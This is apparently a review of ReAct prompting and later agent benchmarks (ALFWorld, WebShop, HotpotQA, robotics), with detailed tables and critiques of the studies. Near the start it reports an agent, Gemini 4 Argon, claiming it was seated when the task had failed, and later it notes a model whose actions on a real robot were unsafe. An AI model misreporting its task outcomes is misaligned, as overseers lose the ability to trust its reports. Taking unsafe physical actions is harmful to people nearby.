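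The planning tasks include 40 from ALFRED and ALFWorld in which the model sees images and has ready-made actions for searching, moving and handling objects. GPT-6 Astra solved 29 of them and Gemini 4 Argon solved 30. Even with these actions, the three open-weight models solved only four to eight each.

Some of the failures would be impossible in ALFWorld's text version, where every valid command takes effect and an agent has little reason to check the result. In seven of the eight tasks that required sitting on a piece of furniture, Gemini 4 Argon got within 20 centimeters of the target and gave the command to sit, yet none of the ten models succeeded at any of the eight. In one of these episodes, Gemini reported that it was seated and stopped.

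### Separating the planner from the body again

The planning and manipulation scores come from different sets of tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how many good plans fail in execution. *PAIR* (Pyo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to BUTLER's experiment by replacing one part of a household robot at a time. The simulated robot does chores with appliances, such as loading and starting a dishwasher. A language model plans, and a separate model trained on demonstrations moves the robot.

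Two such movement models, each tested in three setups, completed none of the 120 test episodes in any setup. Giving the robot a correct plan barely helped. On a subset of 40 episodes, one model completed an average of 6.6% of the plan before its first failure when a language model wrote the plan, and 6.3% when the plan was correct. The other model's average rose from 7.0% to 9.2% with the correct plan.

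The researchers then kept the language model but replaced the movement models with a system that carried out every physical step successfully. The best planner they tried, GPT-6 Luna, completed 57.3% of its plan on average, and the others completed between 10% and 47%. Pyo and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to planning. But unlike BUTLER with perfect vision, these planners worked from camera images, so some failures may have come from misreading the scene. The researchers also didn't test the strongest planners available, such as GPT-6 Astra. Their movement models learned from only 340 demonstrations, and better-trained ones would probably score above zero.

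Using one program to plan and another to move, as BUTLER does, made sense for older language models. In *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026), GPT-4o did better on every task when it instructed a trained controller than when it chose the low-level actions itself.

The evidence is less clear for the strongest current models. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), models write programs that control how a robot manipulates objects. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73.3% of attempts, compared with 27.3% across all nine configurations tested, though it ran in a different harness from most of the others. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), an agent using GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly, with no robot training, and ranked sixth of 14 systems by success rate. On 18 of 26 tasks, though, at least one of eight specially trained systems did better. The agent tied the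 best of the eight on five tasks and beat them all on three.

This kind of control can succeed in simulation and still be unsafe on a physical robot. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra ranked first among public entries on RoboDojo, a manipulation benchmark where other leading language models succeeded in fewer than 2% of trials. The same evaluators had to stop their trials on a real robot because the model's actions were unsafe.

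## How does ReAct prompting work, and what did its authors find?

ReAct, short for "reason" and "act", lets a language model write down its reasoning between actions. Yao and colleagues tested it in 2022 on ALFWorld, a simulated shopping website and two sets of factual questions. On ALFWorld, the model solved 71% of tasks in unseen rooms with the best ReAct prompts, compared with 45% with the best prompts without written reasoning. Combining reasoning with actions worked better than actions alone on all four benchmarks, but on one question set the model did better when it reasoned without acting.

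### Adding language to the set of actions

An ordinary ALFWorld agent chooses from a set of actions $A$, such as "go to fridge 1". ReAct enlarges this set to

$$\hat{A} = A \cup L$$

where $L$ contains every possible piece of text. At each step the model either gives a command from $A$ or writes something from $L$, which Yao and colleagues call a thought.

Unlike a command, a thought can't change the world. It changes only the context $c_t$, the history that the model reads before choosing its next step:

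$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

Here $\hat{a}_t$ is the thought the model has just written. In ALFWorld, the only reply to a thought is "OK."

A thought can help the model choose its next command, even though it adds no information about the house beyond what the model has already read or learned in training. Suppose the agent picked up a knife several steps ago and now has to wash it. Without a thought, the model must produce the command while working out from a long list of replies that it has the knife, that the knife is dirty and that the sink is somewhere else. If it first writes that it has the knife and must go to the sink, the right command follows almost directly from that sentence.

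Since $L$ has no limit, an agent learning from scratch would have little chance of discovering useful thoughts. ReAct therefore needs a model that already writes fluently. Yao and colleagues mainly used PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Instead of training it further, they put exemplars in the prompt. A person makes each exemplar by solving a task and typing their thoughts alongside their actions.

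### One cleaning task, with and without thoughts

In one game from the paper, the agent had to put a clean knife on a countertop in a kitchen with 25 receptacles. The ReAct agent solved it with five thoughts and 16 commands. The table paraphrases the thoughts.

| Step | Content | Purpose of the thought |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | Find and take a knife, clean it at the sink, put it on a countertop | Splitting the goal |
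| Thought | A knife is probably in a cabinet, a drawer, on a countertop or in one of several other places; start with cabinet 1 | Guessing locations |
| 11 commands | Visit six cabinets, three drawers and two countertops | |
| Thought | Found a knife; next, take it | Tracking progress |
| 1 command | Take the knife | |
| Thought | Have the knife; next, clean it at the sink | Tracking progress |
| 2 commands | Go to the sink and clean the knife | |
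| Thought | The knife is clean; next, put it on countertop 1 | Tracking progress |
| 2 commands | Go to the countertop and put the knife there | |

Some of these thoughts were more useful than others. The list of likely places included 23 of the 25 receptacles, all but the coffee machine and the microwave, so it hardly narrowed the search. The agent also walked past six closed cabinets and drawers without opening any of them. An agent without thoughts found the same knife with its second command.

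That agent then picked up the knife but failed to clean it, which should have been the easy part. It went to a countertop and tried to clean the knife there, which doesn't work because the agent has to be at the sink. After the reply "Nothing happens", it tried to take a second knife, then the one it was already holding, and kept repeating the same six commands. Yao and colleagues reported a general pattern in which the model, without thoughts, failed to split goals correctly or lost track of the state of the game.

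### Dense and sparse thoughts

Thoughts are also used to handle unexpected results. One of the question-answering exemplars asks for the elevation of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. The solution starts with a search for the orogeny, which shows that this sector extends into the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" then shows that the name refers to two different regions. The next thought is to search more specifically for the High Plains in the United States, and that page has the answer.

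This solution alternates five thoughts with five actions. A thought before every action suits question answering, where each action depends on what the agent read on the last page. In ALFWorld, an agent can visit six cabinets in a row without needing to reason again. The ALFWorld exemplars therefore contain fewer thoughts, mostly where one subgoal ends and another begins, and the model decides when to write one.

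### The ALFWorld experiment

For each of the six task types, the researchers picked three training games at random and wrote out solutions with thoughts. Each prompt contained two of the three solutions in a given order, which made $3 \times 2 = 6$ prompts per task type. The agent attempted each of the 134 unseen tasks six times, once with each prompt for its task type.

The exemplars always came from the same task type as the test task, so the prompt for a task such as heating an apple included two solved heating tasks.

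Yao and colleagues created the action-only agent's prompts by deleting the thoughts from the same exemplars. They also tested ReAct-IM, whose thoughts could only state the goal and the current subgoal. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Agent | Pick and place | Examine in light | Clean | Heat | Cool | Pick two | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, best of 6 | 92 | 78 | 58 | 96 | 86 | 41 | 71 |
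| ReAct, average | 65 | 55 | 39 | 83 | 76 | 24 | 57 |
| Action-only, best of 6 | 88 | 72 | 42 | 74 | 67 | 41 | 45 |
| ReAct-IM, best of 6 | 62 | 39 | 68 | 87 | 57 | 33 | 53 |
| ReAct-IM, average | 55 | 23 | 59 | 60 | 55 | 24 | 48 |
| BUTLER, best of 8 | 46 | 22 | 39 | 74 | 100 | 24 | 37 |

The worst of the six ReAct trials, at 48%, beat the best action-only trial by about four tasks. ReAct did better in all six matched comparisons. Its relative advantage ranged from 33% to 90% and averaged 62%, which implies that the action-only agent averaged roughly 35%. This consistency is better evidence for ReAct than the gap between each method's best trial, 71% and 45%, because those trials were picked after the results were in.

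The choice of exemplars also mattered a great deal. The action-only agent's scores for each task type, weighted by the number of tasks, average 64%, far above its overall score of 45%. This is probably because the score for each type comes from the best prompt for that type, while the overall score comes from the best single trial. The same weighted average for ReAct is 76%, so with the best prompt for every task type, the advantage of thoughts would have been about 12 points instead of 26. Some of that drop may be luck, because each type has few tasks.

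ReAct did not score highest on every task type. BUTLER solved all 21 cooling tasks, while ReAct's best result was 86%. On pick-two tasks, the best ReAct and action-only results tied at 41%. ReAct-IM did better than ReAct on cleaning tasks, for reasons the paper doesn't explain. It averaged 59% across prompts, compared with ReAct's 39%, a difference of about six tasks out of 31.

### How strong were the trained baselines?

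The 34-point improvement that Yao and colleagues highlight is the difference between ReAct's 71% and BUTLER's 37%. (The 37% comes from a different experiment in the ALFWorld paper than the transfer test, where BUTLER scored 35%.) BUTLER's 37% is the score of a single agent trained on all six task types, while ReAct had separate prompts for each type. Shridhar and colleagues also trained a separate agent for each type. Weighted by the number of tasks, those agents' scores average about 52%, only five points below ReAct's average.

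A trained language model had already done much better than either. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers*, Micheli and Fleuret (2021) trained a version of GPT-2 on demonstrations of all 3,553 training tasks. It solved 95% of the unseen text tasks with 345 million parameters, less than a thousandth of PaLM's. Yao and colleagues mention this result in a footnote but exclude it as a baseline because the model was trained on all task types, though the BUTLER agent that scored 37% was also trained on all of them.

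ReAct's main advantage was that it needed few examples. Each trial used 12 solved games, two for each task type. When Micheli and Fleuret trained GPT-2 on 42 demonstrations, it solved 40% of the unseen tasks. That rose to 60% after it practiced further and learned from its own successes. ReAct averaged 57% with fewer demonstrations and no training, but it used a much larger model.

### Comparison with Inner Monologue

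*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) described the closest earlier method. It used a language model to plan a robot's actions and kept adding feedback to the model's prompt, such as which objects were present or whether the last action had worked. In a simulation with added noise, the robot had to put blocks in bowls of the same color. It succeeded in 56% of attempts when the prompt listed only the objects. The success rate rose to 70% when the prompt also reported whether each action had worked, and to 82% when it described the subgoals achieved so far instead of reporting on each action.

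Yao and colleagues argue that this text is not really an inner monologue, because it only covers the state of the environment and what the agent still has to do. They designed ReAct-IM to test whether a wider range of thoughts helps. Its exemplars include thoughts that restate the current subgoal before almost every command, but none about whether a subgoal is complete, which one comes next or where an object might be. The best ReAct-IM trial scored 53%, compared with 71% for ReAct.

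The ReAct-IM agent also failed the knife game. It wrote that it needed to find a clean knife, when it needed to find a knife and clean it. It then put the dirty knife on the countertop and kept repeating the "put" command. Yao and colleagues suggest that the wording led the model to treat the knife as already clean. Because a wrong thought stays in the context, it can mislead the model for the rest of the game.

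This experiment is weaker evidence about Inner Monologue itself. ReAct-IM imitated the style of Inner Monologue's text in a game that already reports the result of every command. Its thoughts also differed from ReAct's in both content and frequency, so we can't tell which difference caused the lower score. One version of the Inner Monologue robot system did include step-by-step reasoning, and Huang, Xia and colleagues found that this made the model more consistent about which goals it had achieved.

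### Shopping on a simulated website

*WebShop* tests a very different set of actions. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a shopping site from 1.18 million real Amazon products. The agent receives a request, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140. It has to search, open product pages, select options such as size or color, and buy something. The purchase earns a reward of

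$$r = r_{\text{type}} \times \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + p}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

where $p$ is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{type}}$ is low if the product is obviously the wrong kind of thing. Suppose a request has two attributes, one color and a price limit. An agent that gets everything right except the color earns 3/4. Only a reward of 1 counts as a success.

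ReAct and the action-only agent each had one exemplar and attempted 500 requests.

| Shopper | Success rate | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Action-only | 30.1% | 62.3 |
| ReAct | 40.0% | 66.6 |
| Agent trained on human demonstrations | 29.1% | 59.9 |
| Same, with added reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 62.4 |
| Human experts | 59.6% | 82.1 |

The gap of almost ten points between ReAct and the action-only agent is unlikely to be due to chance with this many requests. ReAct still did much worse than people, who succeeded 50% of the time on average. The "experts" were the best seven of 13 trained workers, and they explored more products and reworded their searches more often than the agents did.

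One request was for a 16-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under $50. The action-only agent opened the first result, a pack of 100 strawberry banana crisps for $85, and bought it. The ReAct agent noted how each of three results differed from the request, then opened the third and found that it came in apple cinnamon. It selected that flavor and the 16-pack, and received the full score.

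However, just before selecting the options, the agent wrote a thought that named the pack of six. It still clicked on the right option. Anyone reading the thoughts to check the purchase would have expected it to place the wrong order.

### Answering questions with Wikipedia

The other two benchmarks test factual knowledge. HotpotQA questions require information from at least two Wikipedia passages. In FEVER, the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. The model could search for a page and read its first five sentences, find the next sentence containing a particular phrase, or submit an answer. Yao and colleagues deliberately kept these tools crude so the model had to reason about what to look up.

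They also tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing but can't look anything up. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. On HotpotQA, an answer had to match the stored one exactly.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning only (chain of thought) | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
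| Best combination of ReAct and reasoning only | 35.1 | 64.6 |
| Best systems trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 |

On HotpotQA, PaLM did slightly better when it answered directly than when it used ReAct. On FEVER, ReAct beat reasoning alone by 4.6 points. Yao and colleagues suggest that looking up facts is especially useful for FEVER because true and false claims may differ only in a small detail.

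To find out why the methods failed on HotpotQA, the researchers read 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from each. Among the correct answers, 14% of those from reasoning alone relied on invented facts or reasoning, compared with 6% for ReAct. They sorted the incorrect ones by cause:

| Cause of failure | ReAct | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 47% | 16% |
| Search found nothing useful | 23% | n/a |
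| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer, worded differently from the stored one | 29% | 28% |

With access to Wikipedia, ReAct's failures no longer came from invented facts, but many more came from faulty reasoning. These reasoning errors often involved loops in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions. The action-only agent got stuck in a similar loop in the knife game, so adding thoughts doesn't reliably prevent them. Yao and colleagues suspect the loops were partly caused by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word.

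ReAct and chain-of-thought prompting tended to fail for different reasons, so combining them worked better than using either alone. One combination started with ReAct and, if it had no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA, generated 21 chains of thought and took the most common answer. It scored 35.1 on HotpotQA. The other started with the chains of thought and switched to ReAct if no answer appeared in at least half of them. It scored 64.6 on FEVER.

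### How general were the findings?

Adding thoughts to actions raised PaLM-540B's scores on all four benchmarks, by 1.7 points on HotpotQA, 2.0 on FEVER, 9.9 on WebShop and 26 on ALFWorld. Adding actions to reasoning raised its score on FEVER but lowered it on HotpotQA. In a November 2022 blog post, Yao and colleagues wrote that ReAct "systematically outperforms" both reasoning alone and acting alone. The HotpotQA results in the same post contradict this, because reasoning alone scored higher than ReAct.

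The benefit also depended on the model's size. With the 8-billion- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods on HotpotQA. After the models were trained on 3,000 successful ReAct solutions, it became the best of the four. The trained 8-billion-parameter model beat the 62-billion-parameter model prompted with any of the four methods. Evidently, small models could use the format but couldn't learn it from a few exemplars.

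With ReAct prompts, a second large model, GPT-3, did better than PaLM on two benchmarks and worse on two others. The paper's appendix reports that GPT-3 scored 78.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 70.9% for PaLM, and did slightly better on HotpotQA. The researchers' code release, *ReAct Prompting*, also gives results for the other two benchmarks, where GPT-3 scored lower than PaLM: 54% compared with 62.2% on FEVER, and 35.8% compared with 40% on WebShop. Neither source gives scores for GPT-3 without thoughts, so we can't tell from these figures how much the thoughts helped it.

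Yao and colleagues also argue that people can understand and correct an agent by reading its thoughts. In one ALFWorld game, a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then completed a task it had previously failed. This demonstrates well that thoughts can influence actions, but it is a single game, and the banana chips example shows that thoughts and actions don't always agree.

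None of these experiments tested transfer from one kind of task to another. Each benchmark had its own exemplars, and ALFWorld had separate exemplars for each task type. Verma and colleagues later argued that ReAct succeeds on ALFWorld because the exemplars are similar to the tasks, not because of the thoughts.

### From a prompt to a common agent loop

Researchers soon adopted ReAct as a standard baseline. *Asking Before Acting* (2023), for example, compared against it on ALFWorld using two newer models, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-7B. In their code release, ReAct's developers recommend a different version for other tasks, the "zero-shot" ReAct agent in the software library LangChain, which works without exemplars.

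In later agents, the actions are often calls to software tools instead of commands in a game. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) describes a ReAct agent that writes a thought, uses a tool such as a search engine or code interpreter, reads the result and repeats until it can answer. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) keeps the original notation but also uses a tool call as its example of an action.

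Both descriptions include a thought at every step, as in the question-answering experiments, rather than the sparse thoughts that Yao and colleagues used on ALFWorld. "ReAct" can therefore now mean just the loop of thought, action and observation, with or without exemplars. The 71% from 2022 was for a particular model given two solved examples of the task, so it isn't a good guide to how an agent using only the loop would perform.

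## Does ReAct's gain come from the reasoning or from the examples?

The reasoning and the examples both contribute, and how much each adds depends on the model and the rest of the prompt. When researchers varied parts of ReAct's prompts in 2024, the models they tested solved almost no ALFWorld tasks if both examples came from another task type. Changes to the thoughts usually had smaller and less consistent effects. More recent tests favor the thoughts. In one from October 2026, three models solved 12 to 18 percentage points more tasks when they wrote thoughts than when they didn't. Recent models can also work from an example of a different task, or from none, if the prompt lists the commands.

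### Changing the thoughts

Verma and colleagues reran ReAct on ALFWorld with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, changing one feature of the examples at a time. The team's revised study, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added an agent without thoughts and a second version of GPT-4, and raised GPT-3.5 Instruct's score with ordinary ReAct from 44.7% to 50.7%.

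These models closely copied the format of their examples, so editing the thoughts in the examples also changed what the agent wrote during the test. The table gives success rates in percent from the revised study.

| Thoughts in the exemplars | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 (0314) | GPT-4 (0613) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
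| None | 34.3 | 44.0 | n/a | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| All moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Moved to the start, without object or place names | 41.0 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Sentences in reverse order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Placebo | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| None, but two failed commands added | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Only explanations of the two failed commands | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30.0 |

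Moving all the thoughts to the start raised the success rate of every GPT model by 11 to 20 points. In one published game, the agent had to put a pencil on a shelf. With ordinary ReAct, it wrote that shelf 1 was empty, so it should try another. It then wrote that shelf 2 held a mug, so it should look for an empty one. It never completed the task this way, but it succeeded with a single plan at the start.

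This is good evidence that thoughts don't have to come between actions, but weaker evidence that reasoning doesn't matter, because the plan at the start still splits the goal into steps and lists likely places to search.

Verma and colleagues' placebo test checked more directly whether the content of the thoughts matters, by replacing every thought with advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. The GPT models did about as well as before or slightly better, except for GPT-3.5 Instruct, which dropped about ten points, possibly by chance. Claude 3 Opus, which had the highest score with ordinary ReAct, fell from 56.6% to 30%. It also fell to 30% when its examples contained only explanations of failed commands. The researchers conclude that the content of the thoughts isn't the source of ReAct's performance, but it apparently mattered a lot for Opus.

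To save money, the researchers ran GPT-4 and Opus on only 60 tasks, ten of each type, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. (The published margins are about ten points, which would be right for 100 tasks.) Most of the differences in the Opus and GPT-4 columns could therefore be due to chance. Opus's 27-point drop with placebo thoughts probably isn't, since it amounts to 16 of the 60 tasks.

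### When thoughts get in the way of commands

The largest effect in the table contradicts the original ReAct results. The later version of GPT-4 solved 70% of tasks without thoughts and 26.7% with them, a difference of 26 tasks out of 60. If the thoughts had no effect, removing them shouldn't have helped this much.

Part of the explanation may be that the models handled the format badly. ReAct's original prompt mixes commands and thoughts in one stream of text, and the game has to separate the two. GPT-3.5 Instruct followed 40% of its thoughts with an invalid command, and GPT-3.5 Turbo followed 80%. The Claude models solved nothing until Verma and colleagues told them to give one action at a time with no extra information. The same instruction reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate to 1%.

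GPT-4o scored 0% in every version of the ALFWorld test because it kept adding justifications to its commands, and the game couldn't interpret them. Bhambri and colleagues decided against writing a more tolerant parser because the other models hadn't had one. But with a prompt that used a more explicit format, GPT-4o solved 85.1% of ALFWorld's unseen tasks with ReAct in *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025). Malformed commands have also trapped newer models in loops, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 in *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026).

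Verma and colleagues also kept ReAct's original limit of 100 tokens per output, or roughly 75 words, which was enough for the short thoughts in the exemplars but not for long reasoning. Their results are therefore about brief thoughts in a particular format, written by models that predate the current generation of reasoning models.

The revised study also includes WebShop, but those results are hard to interpret. No model succeeded on more than 8% of requests with any prompt, compared with 40% for PaLM in the original ReAct experiment. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that their randomly chosen requests had less in common with the exemplar. That doesn't seem enough to explain the drop, because the original experiment also used one exemplar for all its requests.

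### Changing the exemplars

In the other half of the study, the researchers kept ReAct's thoughts and changed the solved games.

| Exemplars | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 (0314) | GPT-4 (0613) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the same task type (ordinary ReAct) | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| One from each of the six task types | 32.0 | too long | 23.3 | 23.3 | 50.0 |
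| One from the same type, one from another | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Both from another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Same type, shortest possible solutions | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| Same type, new destination and repeated searching | 30.0 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 46.6 |
| Same type, synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 50.0 |

When both examples came from another task type, every model nearly always failed. GPT-3.5 Instruct succeeded on 7 of 134 tasks, down from 68, and Opus on 4 of 60, down from 34. Small samples can't explain drops this large. The same change cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate from 46.6% to 10.4% when it wrote its whole plan at the start, so the drop didn't depend on having thoughts between actions.

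Verma and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were imitating the examples, which they call approximate retrieval, rather than reasoning about the task. They argue that a model able to reason should cope, since the task types share most of their actions.

### What the wrong exemplars left out

There is a simpler explanation for much of the drop. The prompt never listed ALFWorld's commands, so the agent could learn them only from the exemplars. The researchers paired task types arbitrarily, and in five of the six pairings the exemplars never showed a command that the task required:

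| Task | Exemplars | Command the exemplars never showed |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Examine in light | put |
| Examine in light | Clean and place | use (a lamp) |
| Clean and place | Cool and place | clean |
| Heat and place | Pick and place | heat |
| Cool and place | Pick two and place | cool |
| Pick two and place | Heat and place | none |

An agent that had seen only pick-and-place games had no way to know that it should type "heat apple 1 with microwave 1". If it guessed the wording wrong, the game returned "Nothing happens", so even a person given the same prompt could plan the task perfectly and fail.

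The results with one matched example fit this explanation fairly well. A single example of the right type shows the missing command, and with it Opus and GPT-3.5 Turbo kept their usual scores. Both versions of GPT-4 lost only four tasks out of 60. GPT-3.5 Instruct was the exception, falling from 50.7% to 17.9% even though the example included every command it needed.

A further test seems to avoid the problem of missing commands. Verma and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Instruct exemplars of putting one object somewhere and asked it to put two objects there, which only requires repeating the routine. Its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. In another test, which used heating exemplars for pick-and-place tasks, the success rate fell from 18% to 0%. As described, these results are the best evidence for the researchers' interpretation.

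However, the numbers don't match the description. On the 17 pick-two tasks in the usual test set, one success is 6% and two are 12%, so 9% isn't a possible score. Nor is 18% possible on the 24 pick-and-place tasks. Both sets of figures would fit pairings of tasks and exemplars from the main experiment. On the 23 heating tasks, which had pick-and-place exemplars, 12 successes would be 52% and two would be 9%. On the 17 pick-two tasks, which had heating exemplars, three successes would be 18%. If the figures come from those pairings, the fall from 52% to 9% is another case of a missing command, and only the fall from three successes to none tests what the researchers intended.

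The synonym test has a different flaw. The researchers replaced words in the exemplars with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet" and "saucepan" for "pot", apparently with an automatic search-and-replace that also changed parts of other words. In the published prompt, "potato" has become "saucepanato", and the command "open" has become "oballpointpen". An agent that copied this command would fail to open containers such as the fridge, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's fall to 1.6% doesn't show that synonyms confused it.

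Even with these problems, the finding about exemplars is better supported than the claim that thoughts do nothing. The drop was very large and occurred in every model, while the effect of changing the thoughts varied in size and direction. It remains uncertain whether the models could not plan or only lacked the names of the commands.

Matched exemplars weren't enough by themselves, either, because models still had to apply them correctly to a new room. In *Towards Autonomous Agents*, Dutta and Hsiao (2024) gave ReAct's usual prompts to eight small open-weight models, whose success rates ranged from 8% to 62% on samples of 29 to 103 tasks. One model was asked to put a clean cloth on a countertop, but it picked up a hand towel and kept trying to clean and place it. Another was asked to examine a CD with a desk lamp and tried to pick up the lamp first.

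### Do newer models benefit from written thoughts?

Two later studies compared ReAct with an agent that wrote only commands. Both used all 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks and gave the model one solved example. The 2025 results in the table are from Kim and colleagues, and the 2026 results from Liu, Kang and colleagues, in *Verify-Backtrack Loop*. The last column shows results for ReflAct, a method in which the agent writes about its current state in relation to the goal before each command, instead of planning its next action.

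| Year | Model | No thoughts | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 60.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-4o mini | 43.3% | 53.0% | 66.4% |
| 2025 | Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.1% | 93.3% |
| 2026 | GPT-4o | 67.2% | 85.1% | 93.3% |
| 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4% | 81.3% | 86.6% |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.6% | 84.3% | 86.6% |

ReAct beat the agent without thoughts in all seven comparisons. Liu and colleagues found the same in ScienceWorld and in both test sets of AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated phone apps. The gain varied widely. On the easier AppWorld set, thoughts raised GPT-4o's success rate from 17.9% to 48.8%, but Qwen3.5-9B's only from 14.3% to 17.3%. The gain can also depend on test details, since GPT-4o without thoughts scored nine points lower in the 2026 study than in the 2025 one.

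The ReflAct results are evidence that the content of a thought matters. ReAct and ReflAct agents both write something before every command, so the extra text alone can't explain the difference in their results. For Llama 3.1 8B, changing what the thoughts were about helped far more than adding ReAct's thoughts had.

Kim and colleagues also looked at how a thought affects the next command. In a game where Llama 3.1 8B had to heat an apple, they stopped after the agent opened the microwave and inserted different thoughts. A relevant thought made the right command more likely, and a false one made wrong commands more likely. They then measured the model's uncertainty across all 134 tasks as the entropy of its choice of command:

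$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid c)\,\log \pi(a \mid c)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid c)$ is the probability of command $a$ given everything in the context $c$, including any thought. Average entropy fell from 1.23 without thoughts to 0.30 with them. If the logarithm is natural, this is like going from an even choice among 3.4 commands to an even choice among 1.3.

Greater certainty helps only if the thought is right. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B failed some tasks with ReAct that they had solved without thoughts. In one, an agent looking for a bar of soap planned to return to a cabinet it had already searched.

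More deliberation doesn't always help, either. Liu and colleagues' own method has the model keep a stack of subgoals, check whether each is feasible and diagnose repeated failures. It raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate from 84.3% with ReAct to 94.8%. But when they removed only the feasibility checks, Qwen3.5-9B solved 76.1% of tasks, fewer than with plain ReAct.

### Do newer models need matched exemplars?

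Liu and colleagues gave their ALFWorld agents an exemplar of the right task type, so we can't tell from those results whether ReAct's gain comes from the reasoning or from the examples. Their ScienceWorld test is more informative because it covered 24 types of task, but the prompt always contained the same exemplar, a game about mixing green paint. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 57.8% of the tasks with ReAct, and GPT-4o solved 50.7%. The prompt also described the available actions, which Verma and colleagues' prompt did not.

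ALFWorld agents can do without examples, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with Cui and colleagues' bare prompt. Some recent studies leave solved games out of their ALFWorld prompts. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) gives a one-line description of each command. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) asks for a thought and an action in ReAct's format and lists the available actions at each turn.

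An exemplar can also help without closely resembling the task. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models answered questions about small worlds made of connected locations, each labeled with a fruit. Exemplars from worlds with the same connections but different labels improved performance, even though copying their answers wouldn't have worked. Exemplars from different worlds also helped Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models with web tasks, the board game Othello and ARC-AGI puzzles.

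None of these studies repeated the ALFWorld exemplar swap on a current model with the commands listed in the prompt. That experiment would separate knowledge of the commands from the ability to plan. The ScienceWorld results suggest that a current model's performance would drop much less than that of the 2024 models did.

### How far can a model get without deliberating?

The strongest models are becoming harder to test without reasoning. In *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers couldn't turn off reasoning in five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Removing thoughts from the prompt doesn't stop such a model from reasoning, though a harness may discard the reasoning between turns.

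The benchmark is named after the psychological distinction between fast, automatic judgment (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). It includes "System-1 models", which assign probabilities to a list of options without writing any text. Chen and colleagues tested models on single decisions and in 127 complete environments, including ALFWorld, TextWorld and ScienceWorld as well as robotics and driving environments. At each step, the harness carried out the option that the model rated most probable. The table shows some of the results.

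| Model | Correct single steps | Success in complete environments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 71.3% | 32.9% |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B (System-1 model) | 67.8% | 26.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna, reasoning off | 69.1% | 22.9% |
| Jev (System-1 model) | 67.8% | 17.4% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 (System-1 model) | 65.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.8% | 5.7% |

Gemma-4-31B had the highest success rate, 32.9%, and the four smallest System-1 models reached at most 3.1%. Three models chose the right step equally often but had very different success rates in complete environments. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors build up because a wrong action changes every later situation. If a task took ten steps and allowed no mistakes, a model that was right 67.8% of the time would finish it in about 2% of attempts ($0.678^{10} \approx 0.02$). The higher success rates in the table imply that many of the tasks are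 shorter or more forgiving, and that some models recover better than others.

These low scores don't show that the models did poorly because they didn't reason. The researchers made some environments harder when random choices or most models did too well. They also didn't run any of the strongest reasoning models in the complete environments, so we can't tell how much reasoning would have helped.

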